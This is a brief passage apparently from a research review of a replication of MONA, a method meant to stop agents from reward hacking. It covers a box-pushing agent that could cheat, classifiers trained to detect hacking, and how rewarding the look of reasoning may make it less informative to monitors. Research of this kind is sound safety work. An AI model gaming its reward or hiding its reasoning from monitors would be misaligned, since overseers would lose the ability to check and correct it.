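The first two rows come from the original researchers' released data, so they aren't an independent replication. In the third, the agent mostly failed to push a box into a hole, so it was also unlikely to manage the longer sequence needed to cheat. Heath attributes the poor performance to insufficient training, which lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. One of the classifiers was trained to recognise hacking, while MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise it. The result therefore leaves open whether learned approval can be both safe and useful.

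Rewarding how written reasoning looks may also make it less informative to readers. However, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that further training can restore much of the lost information.
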